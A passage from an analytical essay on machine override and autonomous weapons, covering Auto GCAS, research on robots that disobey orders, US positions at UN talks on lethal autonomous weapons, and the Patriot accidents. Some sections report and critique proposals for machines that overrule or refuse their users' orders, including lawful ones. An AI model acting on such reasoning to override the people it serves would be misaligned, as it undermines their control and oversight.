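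If they are right, the US example is unusually favourable. An unconscious pilot is like the distracted driver, since Auto GCAS supplies a pull-up that the pilot has failed to make. A disoriented pilot who is pulling towards the ground is more like the driver changing lanes, and may need the override just as much but would probably resent it more at the time.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines sometimes have to take authority on their own when safety is a major concern. Their model supports this as a way to prevent accidents, but it doesn't show how often a machine should do it, because they compare the probabilities of each kind of error without weighing how harmful each one would be.

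### Robots that disobey orders

A machine can be unsure what its user wants, as well as unsure about facts such as whether the pilot has seen the ground. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot, by which they mean any autonomous system, that learns its user's preferences from the orders it receives and may disobey an order that seems to go against those preferences. They would want a self-driving car to yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual by accident.

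In their model, the user knows how much each feature of an outcome matters and the robot doesn't. The user gives good orders more often than bad ones but makes mistakes. The probability of ordering an action *a* is proportional to

exp(Q(a) / β)

where *Q(a)* is the action's value to the user and *β* measures how error-prone the user is. When *β* is close to zero, the user almost always gives the best order. When it is very large, the orders are practically random. The robot works backwards from the orders to the preferences that would best explain them, then does what those preferences recommend.

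Milli and colleagues define a robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it can expect to produce compared with obeying every order. They prove that this advantage is never negative for an ideal robot, one that has the right model and chooses the best option on the evidence, because obeying is always one of its options. They also prove that such a robot obeys every order only if the user never makes a mistake. In simulations, robots eventually gained more from disobeying error-prone users, but took longer to learn what those users wanted because the users' orders were a less reliable guide.

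This is about the strongest theoretical support the US claim could have. It shows that a machine can serve a person's aims better by sometimes refusing their commands than by always obeying. But the proof assumes that the machine's model of the person is correct.

Suppose a car is designed as if its driver cared only about time and fuel. The driver asks for the coast road for the view, but the motorway is faster and uses less fuel. No weighting of time and fuel can explain the order, so the car treats it as a mistake and takes the motorway, however often the driver asks. In the simulations, robots that didn't account for something the user cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could leave the user worse off than a blindly obedient machine would.

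Giving the robot irrelevant features was much less harmful. If the car also allowed for a preference about the colour of road signs, it could explain more of its driver's orders and would obey more of them while it learned. Robots with extra features still did better than ones that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model of what people want.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first several orders unconditionally, and checks how often it would have chosen to follow an order if it had seen only that one. A robot with a sound model, using their simpler method of estimation, should nearly always choose to obey, since one order is rarely enough to show that the user has made a mistake. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying.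 In simulations with ten trial orders, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

Their robot learns over many orders, whereas a pilot about to hit a hill needs rescuing once. Auto GCAS can work without learning because it relies on a single preference that nearly every pilot has, not to hit the ground. That model is incomplete for a Cessna pilot, who wants to land at the end of every flight, sometimes on a runway the software has no record of. Hook and colleagues tested the NASA system on recorded flights and found that it would have overridden the pilot in about a third of them, which is good evidence that its model of what pilots want near a runway was incomplete.

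## How do states argue that weapons without manual control carry out a commander's intention?

Auto GCAS serves one aim that nearly every pilot shares, but commanders' aims change from one attack to the next, so someone has to pass them on to the weapon before launch. In its 2018 working paper, the United States argued that weapons can carry out these aims without manual control, and that states should judge the weapons by whether they do. The fighter aircraft example in paragraph 11 is a small part of that argument.

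### Control as a means

The US delegation held that control over a weapon "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Its main reason was that existing weapons treaties are meant to make armies follow the rules that protect civilians, and set no general standard for how closely soldiers must control their weapons. Control can help an army meet its obligations, but a soldier with complete manual control of a rifle can still fire it into a crowd.

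The delegation also had a practical reason. Control systems differ so much that lessons from one weapon may be of little use for another.

It then argued that autonomous functions had given states more control over the use of force. A gunner who fires an ordinary shell controls the gun, but wind and small aiming errors also affect where the shell lands. Someone who launches a homing missile such as the Javelin gives up control of its flight but is more likely to hit the target they chose, much as Di Nucci gains control of his bicycle by leaving it to a lock.

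The delegation thought that less human involvement might be more appropriate for the Phalanx and two other American missile defences, Aegis and Patriot, because a human gunner would be slower and less accurate. It expected such cases to become more common as the technology improves.

The commander makes the legal judgement, so the weapon does not need to understand the law. It applies a much simpler test that the commander expects to give the same result. For example, a commander who has established that an enemy headquarters complex is a lawful target can confine an autonomous weapon to that complex, much as artillery officers bombard an area of ground. Engineers can also build a sensor that responds only to signals civilians rarely produce, such as the emissions of a military radar.

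### Who is responsible for the strike?

If Anna lends Ben a rifle and Ben decides to shoot a neighbour, most of the blame is Ben's, because his decision comes between Anna's act and the death. The US delegation argued that an autonomous weapon cannot come between a commander and a death in this way, because machines are "not intervening moral agents". On this view, a weapon's computer responds to its sensors as people programmed it to, so commanders and operators remain as responsible as if they had aimed by hand.

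This answers the worry that nobody would be to blame for a wrongful strike, but it doesn't show that the weapon carries out anyone's intention. A commander may be responsible for the death of a bus passenger whom nobody meant to attack, just as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite the owner never wanted. The US therefore still needs to explain which strikes are intended.

### When an authorised attack becomes unintended

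US policy addresses this by defining what counts as a failure, which it calls an unintended engagement. The working paper takes the definition from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The obvious example is accidentally killing civilians or friendly troops. A strike on the right building can also count if it harms the neighbours more than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

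An engagement can be unintended even when the sensors work perfectly and the weapon hits exactly what the commander authorised. In the paper's cease-fire example, the commander authorised the attack during fighting that has since stopped.

This makes the American standard stricter than it first appears. If only the commander's intention at launch counted, the strike would be intended, because it matches the order. The delegation allows that a significant change in the facts can make the strike unintended, which implies that a strike should also match what the commander would want when it happens. Wood's account of control, by contrast, depends on what people understood and decided before launch.

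A weapon's sensors can't detect a cease-fire, so the directive requires a weapon that can't finish within a set time to stop or seek further input. The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is that something will happen to make the commander want to call off the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 2 per cent in any hour. It is then about 1 in 12,000 for a missile that flies for 15 seconds, and 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 per cent, for a weapon that searches for a day.

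### The directive's safeguards

The time limit is one of several requirements meant to keep a weapon's actions in line with its users' intentions:

| Safeguard | What the 2012 directive requires | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trials in realistic conditions, allowing for enemy countermeasures and unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings | The weapon behaves in ways its designers did not foresee |
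| Safeties and anti-tamper mechanisms | Protection against unauthorised use | Somebody else fires the weapon |
| Training | Operators and commanders understand the system's abilities and limits | People use the weapon for a task it can't do |
| Clear interface | Trained operators can understand it, follow the system's status, and turn functions on and off | Operators misread what the weapon is doing |
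| Time limit | The weapon finishes in time, stops, or seeks further input | The facts change before the strike |

Senior officials must also review weapons that use autonomy in new ways, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

The emphasis on training comes partly from studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The US delegation concluded from them that such failures often result from operator error, which better training and adherence to procedure could prevent. The directive therefore requires commanders to use each weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing. It also requires officials to certify that operators have been trained, whereas the Lion Air pilots had no comparable preparation for MCAS.

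Most of these safeguards apply before launch. A weapon that loses contact after launch can still stop when its time limit expires, but nobody can tell it whether to continue.

The Pentagon replaced the 2012 directive in January 2023. The new version still requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not require a person to approve each strike. It adds a geographic limit to the existing time limit, so a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator.

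The delegation preferred that states review their own weapons and share what they learn, rather than turn practices like these into international standards. It argued that technology could quickly make such standards obsolete, and that a weapon which would be indiscriminate if built today might put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives if built with future technology.

### From one tank to any tank

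The 2018 paper did not separate targets that an operator has identified from targets that a weapon finds by following its programming. It denied that either case involves delegating a decision to a machine. Two years later, in the United States' *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), a statement to the same expert group, the delegation distinguished three uses of autonomy:

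1. The weapon carries out, more accurately and reliably, a person's intent to strike a specific target or target group.
2. The technology informs a person's decision.
3. The weapon selects and engages targets although the operator, on activating it, has "not expressly intended to strike a specific target" or group of targets.

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge, and a soldier aims a Javelin missile at one of them. The soldier intends to hit that tank. If the missile hits a different one, it has missed its target, even if the commander is pleased with the result.

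Software might instead report that a shape under some trees is a tank. The commander then forms an intention about that shape, but whether attacking it serves the larger aim depends on the accuracy of the report. The US delegation asked when the law allows a decision-maker to rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

Finally, the commander might launch a weapon to destroy any tank that approaches the bridge in the next hour. Hitting any tank in that category would fulfill this intention. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A ship's crew who switch on a Phalanx before any missile has appeared have an even more general intention, which is mainly to protect the ship.

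The more general an intention is, the easier it is to carry out, because more outcomes fit it. But under US policy, the commander's intention can't be as general as destroying whatever matches the weapon's sensor profile. If it were, only a malfunction could produce an unintended engagement. A weapon whose sensors work as built can still mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, and the policy counts accidental attacks on friendly forces as unintended. The intended target has to be the category the commander had in mind, such as enemy tanks, and the sensor profile is only a way of finding its members.

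Even on that reading, the commander decides less than someone who picks out one tank and can look for civilians beside it. A commander who authorises attacks on any tank in an area has to estimate the danger to civilians before knowing where the strikes will fall. The US delegation acknowledged this difficulty by asking which factors should inform a judgement of proportionality when the weapon selects the target.

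It also proposed that militaries take precautions with these weapons, such as monitoring them, warning civilian aircraft and ships to stay away, and using mechanisms that sink torpedoes to the bottom if they miss. Warnings reduce the number of civilians in the area without changing the weapon, so anything the weapon finds there is more likely to be a target the commander intended.

### Who wants people to keep control?

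In the 2020 statement, the United States also said that the law of war does not require "human control" as such. Other governments disagree, though they don't all want the same thing. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons. Taken strictly, that means control during each attack, which a commander doesn't have after launching a weapon that can't be recalled.

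Russia told the same meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted references to control on the understanding that they don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Governments can therefore all endorse "control" but disagree about whether anyone needs to be able to stop the weapon.

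### A text that joins judgement and control

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft negotiating text from the GGE on LAWS in Geneva, covers autonomous weapons even if a person has set the parameters of their targets. The expert group had provisionally agreed on much of the draft by 18 December 2025.

The draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that these weapons comply with international law. The phrase combines judgement and control, which the United States had separated. The draft follows the American view that control is a means rather than an end in itself, but makes control a requirement.

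According to the draft, states should ensure such judgement and control through measures including these:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
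- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The draft calls for limiting the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, which implies that it may undertake more than one. The draft thus calls for control over an operation and its effects, without requiring a separate human decision for every strike. This is closer to Wood's limits on a weapon's range, time and targets than to a strict reading of Austria's demand. The draft also adopts much of the American list of safeguards. To reduce the risk of unintended engagements, it recommends understandable interfaces, clear instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and can't do.

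A group of states that supported the phrase noted "growing convergence" around it in ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) counts 42 states in that group, which was ready to begin negotiations based on the draft.

The United States was more critical. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its objections that the term was new, that the law of war did not require it, and that combining judgement and control "in a single package" left more room for different interpretations. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and specific measures for meeting them.

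### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In March 2026 the US tried to replace the term "human control", but a revised draft in July still required human judgement and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft a strong basis for negotiating a treaty, though it wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships.

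The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the proposed limit with the example of a civilian bus. The bus becomes a military objective when an army uses it to carry troops, but it returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. As in the American cease-fire example, the facts change after the commander has decided. A tank is unlikely to become a civilian vehicle in that time, so an order to destroy tanks is less likely to become outdated than an order to destroy buses carrying troops.

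At the final session, delegations also argued about where to put the word "human". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland had suggested edits linking the two as things a human exercises, and Singapore welcomed the effort. Türkiye and the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later described the text using the phrase "control and human judgment". That word order could let a state argue that the control need not be human, although Human Rights Watch reads the adopted text as requiring both human control and human judgment.

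The group adopted its report by consensus on 5 September. Human Rights Watch says the final version drops references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on issues including the exercise of human judgement.

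Dropping predictability is surprising if the aim is to carry out commanders' intentions, since a commander can hardly do that with an unpredictable weapon. The Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated". The disagreement may have been partly about which terms counted as law. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed terms of the law of war. The US delegate said the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one. A government could therefore require its own weapons to be predictable while refusing to describe predictability as an international legal requirement.

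The definition of an autonomous weapon came to depend on a distinction much like the one the United States had drawn in 2020. Before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If the weapon chooses which objects to attack within a category, it still counts as autonomous. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation explained that weapons sent against specific targets are excluded because a human has already made the critical judgement. On this understanding, the definition covers a weapon sent to find any tank near a bridge but not a missile sent at one chosen tank.

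### The Review Conference

The report was not binding, and left the next step to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules relatively soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so one objection could have blocked that approach.

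Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise under which the expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, calls this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and says that a binding agreement is still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

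## Does the comparison with aircraft hold for weapons?

Auto GCAS is evidence about autonomous weapons only if they share the features that make it a good override. A weapon that searches for its own targets differs from Auto GCAS in at least five ways. Published critics, writing about weapons and not aircraft, have raised two of these. The ICRC (2026) doubts that general target profiles can capture what makes many targets lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, object to how long a weapon may act after its commander's last decision. The other three are inferences from how the two kinds of machine work.

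| Question | Auto GCAS | A weapon that searches for targets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the machine measure its goal? | Yes, as clearance above a terrain map | Only partly, because a target's status depends on context | Published critics (ICRC) |
| Who suffers an error? | Mostly the pilot | Mostly people other than the user | Inference |
| Does it prevent an event or start one? | It prevents a crash | It starts an attack | Inference |
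| How soon does control return? | Usually within seconds | When the mission ends, or never | Published critics (Amoroso and Tamburrini) |
| Can anyone undo the act? | Usually, by flying back down | No | Inference |

The terrain that Auto GCAS steers away from is a hazard no matter who is using it, but whether a weapon may lawfully strike a target can depend on what people are doing. A school becomes a military objective if an army moves its headquarters in, and a soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders. The ICRC warns that such judgements depend on "nuanced, context-dependent cues", and that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that such critics misunderstand the law, which forbids people to attack civilians deliberately or indiscriminately. On that reading, a commander could presumably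 use a weapon that can't recognise civilians in a place where there are none. But the case for letting Auto GCAS overrule a disoriented pilot is that it measures the danger better than the pilot can, and that case doesn't extend to a weapon that relies on its commander to know who is in the area.

Pilots have more chance to consent to the risk of an error than people in a weapon's search area do. Test pilots helped set the Auto GCAS trigger, and pilots like them bear most of the risk if it is wrong. A bulldozer driver in a weapon's search area has no say in the confidence threshold for firing, and would probably want it set higher than the commander does. Even if the weapon carries out the commander's intention perfectly, that is a weaker justification than it is for aircraft, because people may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on strangers.

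When Auto GCAS has doubtful data and does nothing, the pilot faces a danger that already existed, whereas a searching weapon that does nothing doesn't strike. The first requirement of Auto GCAS is to do no harm. Designers can't give a weapon that requirement, because its function is to harm. The nearest substitute is "do no harm to the wrong people", which the weapon can follow only if it can identify them.

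A fired bullet can't be recalled either, but a soldier with a rifle can hold fire until the last moment. The commander of a weapon that nobody can recall has to make the final decision at launch.

Missile defences such as the Phalanx resemble Auto GCAS much more closely. An incoming missile is comparatively easy to recognise by its speed and path, the crew who switched the system on are among those who die if it fails, and the system stops an attack that somebody else has started. The comparison with aircraft therefore holds fairly well for a ship defending itself, but poorly for a weapon sent to look for people.

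### A weapon that refuses to fire

The closest counterpart to Auto GCAS would be a weapon that aborts an attack its operator has ordered. Suppose a pilot releases a guided bomb at a railway bridge, and a passenger train comes onto the bridge while the bomb is falling. The pilot wants to cut a supply line, not to kill passengers. A bomb that detected the train and steered into the river would override the pilot's command but carry out the pilot's intention. If the detection was wrong, the pilot could usually come back and attack again.

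In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose weapons of roughly this kind. People would still choose the targets, but the weapon could "disobey a target order" if it detected a protected object or behaviour that the planners had not expected. It would look for the items on a short, fixed list, including the Red Cross symbol, the locations of protected sites, and signals of surrender.

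The list is deliberately short. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, including whether the expected harm is proportionate. Galliott and Scholz think that this much reasoning gives a machine more opportunities to make fatal errors of its own. A weapon that can only refuse an attack has less to interpret. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar choice when they gave it one danger to detect and one manoeuvre to perform.

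One objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz answer that such false marking is already a crime, and that armies could expose it by checking markings with the Red Cross. Their weapon also reacts only to *unexpected* protected objects, so planners who know that a marking is false can still attack. But the same rule means that if planners have seen the red cross on a real hospital and wrongly dismissed it as a trick, the weapon apparently won't save the patients.

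Enemies could also attack the software. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like wear on a stop sign, and an image classifier read it as a 45-mph speed limit every time. Somebody could hide a red cross from a weapon in the same way. Galliott and Scholz reply that a second team's system, which locates the sign before classifying it, recognised the altered signs every time. They attribute the original result partly to the use of hand-cropped pictures, but accept that the question needs more research.

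Weapons can use other sensors besides cameras. *A Next Generation Protective Emblem* explains that protected sites and vehicles can also identify themselves with infrared markings, lights, radio signals or radar beacons. But most civilians carry no emblem. Such a weapon could not distinguish a family on a tractor from anything else that isn't on its list, so it would protect ambulances much better than it would protect refugees.

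Commanders might also check targets less carefully if they expected the weapon to catch their mistakes, just as some test pilots thought Auto GCAS would change how they flew. A soldier could also die because the weapon did not fire, for example if a gunman were shooting from beside an ambulance. Designers would therefore have to decide whether the soldier could overrule the weapon, as a pilot can overrule Auto GCAS.

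John Forge, a philosopher of science, objects to designing such weapons at all. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he argues that providing a new means to harm is justified only if there is good reason to believe it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. Designers can't know this, he says, because others can copy a design and use it for decades. For example, the Soviet T-34 tank helped defeat Nazi Germany and later helped crush the Hungarian Revolution. Galliott replies that Forge's standard is too demanding, and that people with the skill to make weapons safer have a duty to do so.

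Forge's argument is weaker against the refusal function than against the weapon that contains it. He holds designers responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, and this function's is to stop a killing. Adding it to a missile that an army already owns creates no new means to harm, unless it makes the army more willing to fire.

Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, want future machines to refuse much more. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects human error "for the better", although they acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of the 737 MAX. Their machine would keep reassessing whether an attack was proportionate and would check whether its commander was acting from a flaw such as vengefulness. It would reject even a lawful order if it found that the order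 resulted from human error. Their most extreme test case is an order to launch nuclear weapons.

Expecting a machine to detect revenge stretches the aircraft comparison too far. Angle of attack is a physical quantity, and sensors still got it wrong on Qantas 72 and the two MAX flights, whereas no sensor exists for revenge. A commander who orders a lawful attack on the unit that killed his friends may be acting from both revenge and sound military judgement, and it isn't clear what the machine should do in that case.

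A weapon that refuses to fire on marked hospitals is therefore a good example for the US claim that taking control away from users can carry out their intentions. But it gives little support to the case for weapons that choose their own targets, because those must recognise everything their users would want to spare, not just a few things they would never want to hit.

### Is control at the planning stage enough?

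Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour strict limits. They reject the view, which they call the Dutch approach, that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They also cite the Red Cross, which directly rejected the American formula in 2019 when it said that using autonomy to "effectuate the intention" of commanders does not adequately capture the control the law requires.

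Amoroso and Tamburrini think human control has three functions. It should stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Planning can serve these functions when an army knows where a target is. It works much less well when a weapon looks for targets of opportunity, because the planners have not seen what the weapon will find.

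Their main argument is that a state must take care to protect civilians throughout an attack, and it can act only through its agents. If those agents lose all influence over the weapon once it is in the air, the state still has the duty but no means of fulfilling it. This problem gets worse the longer the weapon circles.

They do not want one rule for every weapon. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

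| Level | Division of labour | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person approves each attack | Targets chosen during planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto it | Defences against incoming shells and missiles |
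| 5 | A program selects and attacks, following goals people set earlier | Nowhere |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat two uses of the British Brimstone missile differently. They place several homing missiles fired together at "that specific line of enemy tanks" at level 1, because a person chose all the tanks, even though the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves. Brimstone can also search an area marked on a map and strike any valid targets it finds there, which they think leaves a link missing between the person's decision and the target. An early version that could only work autonomously did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

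Their case is strong against a weapon that searches for hours among civilians. It is less clear against a missile that searches a small area for a few seconds. They concede that planning could be enough if the limits were so tight that people had in effect made every targeting decision. Wood's limits on time, place and target type are meant to achieve the same result. The two sides disagree about how tight the limits must be and how much a person adds by watching.

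### People in direct control also make mistakes

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, British, French and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel, and all 26 people on board died. A controller on a US radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s didn't know this.

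Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes this accident in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She notes that one government investigation found 130 human errors behind it. The pilots had manual control and decided to fire. They intended to enforce the zone against Iraq, but their decision to fire defeated that intention. Here, a weapon that recognised friendly helicopters and blocked the command to fire would have served its user.

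Cummings argues that we should expect such errors. People under time pressure don't weigh all the relevant information, and even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act. Giving them a camera and an abort button adds another rushed decision. She thinks the most meaningful control comes earlier, when people decide which targets to attack and under what conditions.

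Her other example shows that early decisions go wrong too. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps had led to the wrong coordinates, and a review failed to catch the mistake. The satellite-guided bomb therefore defeated the intention behind the order by carrying it out precisely. A built-in list of embassies might have prevented the strike, but not if somebody had compiled the list from the same maps.

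Cummings wants to replace the demand for meaningful human control with one for "meaningful human certification". A person would certify that the target was legitimate, and engineers would have to prove that the weapon could identify it better than people could in similar circumstances. States already have a legal duty to test new weapons adequately, as *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* notes, but Cummings's standard is higher. In 2019 she thought that missiles aimed at fixed, well-mapped targets met it and that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. Machine vision has changed a great deal since, so her judgment about moving targets needs fresh tests, though the standard itself doesn't depend on the state of the technology.

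Showing that the comparison holds for weapons requires evidence from battlefield-like conditions. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) criticises the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller for relying on manufacturers' figures, such as a scanner's "nearly 95%" certainty in recognising weapons. That figure came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping centres and hotels. Even if it held in war, it might not be good enough. Suppose a scanner flags 95 per cent of armed people and 5 per cent of unarmed ones. In a district with 10 armed fighters and 990 unarmed civilians, it would flag about 10 fighters and 50 civilians.

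Schwarz and Renic also say that autonomous weapons should be judged by what they do in practice, not as imagined systems of perfect rationality. Human control should be judged the same way. Schwarz and Renic describe a targeting process in which a person may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. It proves nothing to compare a flawless machine with a tired operator, or an unreliable machine with a thoughtful operator.

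### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies approaching objects and can fire with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators believed they were its target. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot after the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

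The US delegation in Geneva attributed accidents of this kind mainly to operator error, which better training could prevent. The official investigations spread the blame more widely. In 2004, the British board of inquiry said the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. It also criticised the rules for firing and the crew's training, and thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

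The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted the many chances for a mistake, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, so a classifier can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still make errors that kill people on its own side.

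Operator error is hard to separate from system design here. The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado made a mistake by trusting the software, but they had been trained to trust it. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Patriot accidents as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. If that is right, an operator's power to hold fire protects people only when the operator has a reason to doubt the machine and time to act on that doubt.

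The Hornet case may be worse for the US claim. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anybody to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough for it to fire.

The Patriot also complicates the favourable comparison between missile defence and Auto GCAS. It was meant to prevent an attack and protect its own crew, and it could measure its targets' speed and path. It failed because those measurements were not always enough to identify the target. Auto GCAS doesn't have this problem, because it has to avoid all terrain and doesn't need to tell friend from enemy.

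### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

The United States argues that people remain responsible for what their weapons do because machines aren't moral agents. Two philosophers reach nearly the opposite conclusion. As Galliott and Forge describe their work, Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) argue that advanced robots will do things for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

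1. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
2. Some machines will change their own rules of action as they learn.
3. Neither the designer nor the user sufficiently controls what such a machine then does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't seem fully responsible for everything they do, but not mature enough to bear the responsibility themselves.

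Galliott thinks this thought experiment creates a problem that doesn't exist. Even the most autonomous systems involve much human work, and designers know their programming may be imperfect. He would divide responsibility among designers, manufacturers, users and the governments that regulate them. This is a good reply to the third step if the standard is negligence. Someone who releases a machine knowing it may go wrong risks other people's lives, even without knowing how it will go wrong.

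This reply is weaker in criminal law. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that convicting someone of an international crime requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Suppose a commander follows every procedure and the weapon destroys a bus for reasons no one could have predicted. The commander didn't intend to hit the bus or know the weapon would hit it, and was not reckless. The programmers can say they never chose the target, and the commander can say the software was too complex to predict. The American point that machines are not moral agents does not help, because the gap in responsibility comes from what people didn't know, not from the machine having a will of its own.

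Rules can narrow this gap. The Geneva draft's restriction on learning during a mission would remove the case that worries Matthias and Sparrow most, but a weapon can also behave in ways its users don't expect in situations its designers never tested.

Human control also does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for a mistake. The Black Hawk shootdown involved 130 errors, so nearly everyone could point to someone else's mistake. The US Air Force court-martialled one officer, who had been on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him.

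The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the reverse problem, in which the blame goes to the wrong person. In a 2019 paper, she describes how people blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots stalled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. The arguments over the Patriot crews and the 737 MAX pilots follow a similar pattern.

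Elish's finding is awkward for the US position because it shows that people can be held responsible unfairly. A rule that commanders and operators always answer for their weapons would close Sparrow's responsibility gap, but it would punish operators for failures they could hardly have prevented if they had a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the screen. Responsibility has to go to someone who had the knowledge and opportunity to act differently. For the Patriot, that includes the people who wrote the classification criteria and the training.

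### Why human choice might matter anyway

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that even if engineers solved all these problems and built weapons that obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, there would still be strong reasons to keep people in control of each attack. They start from the fact that the laws of war *permit* soldiers to kill enemy combatants but don't require it.

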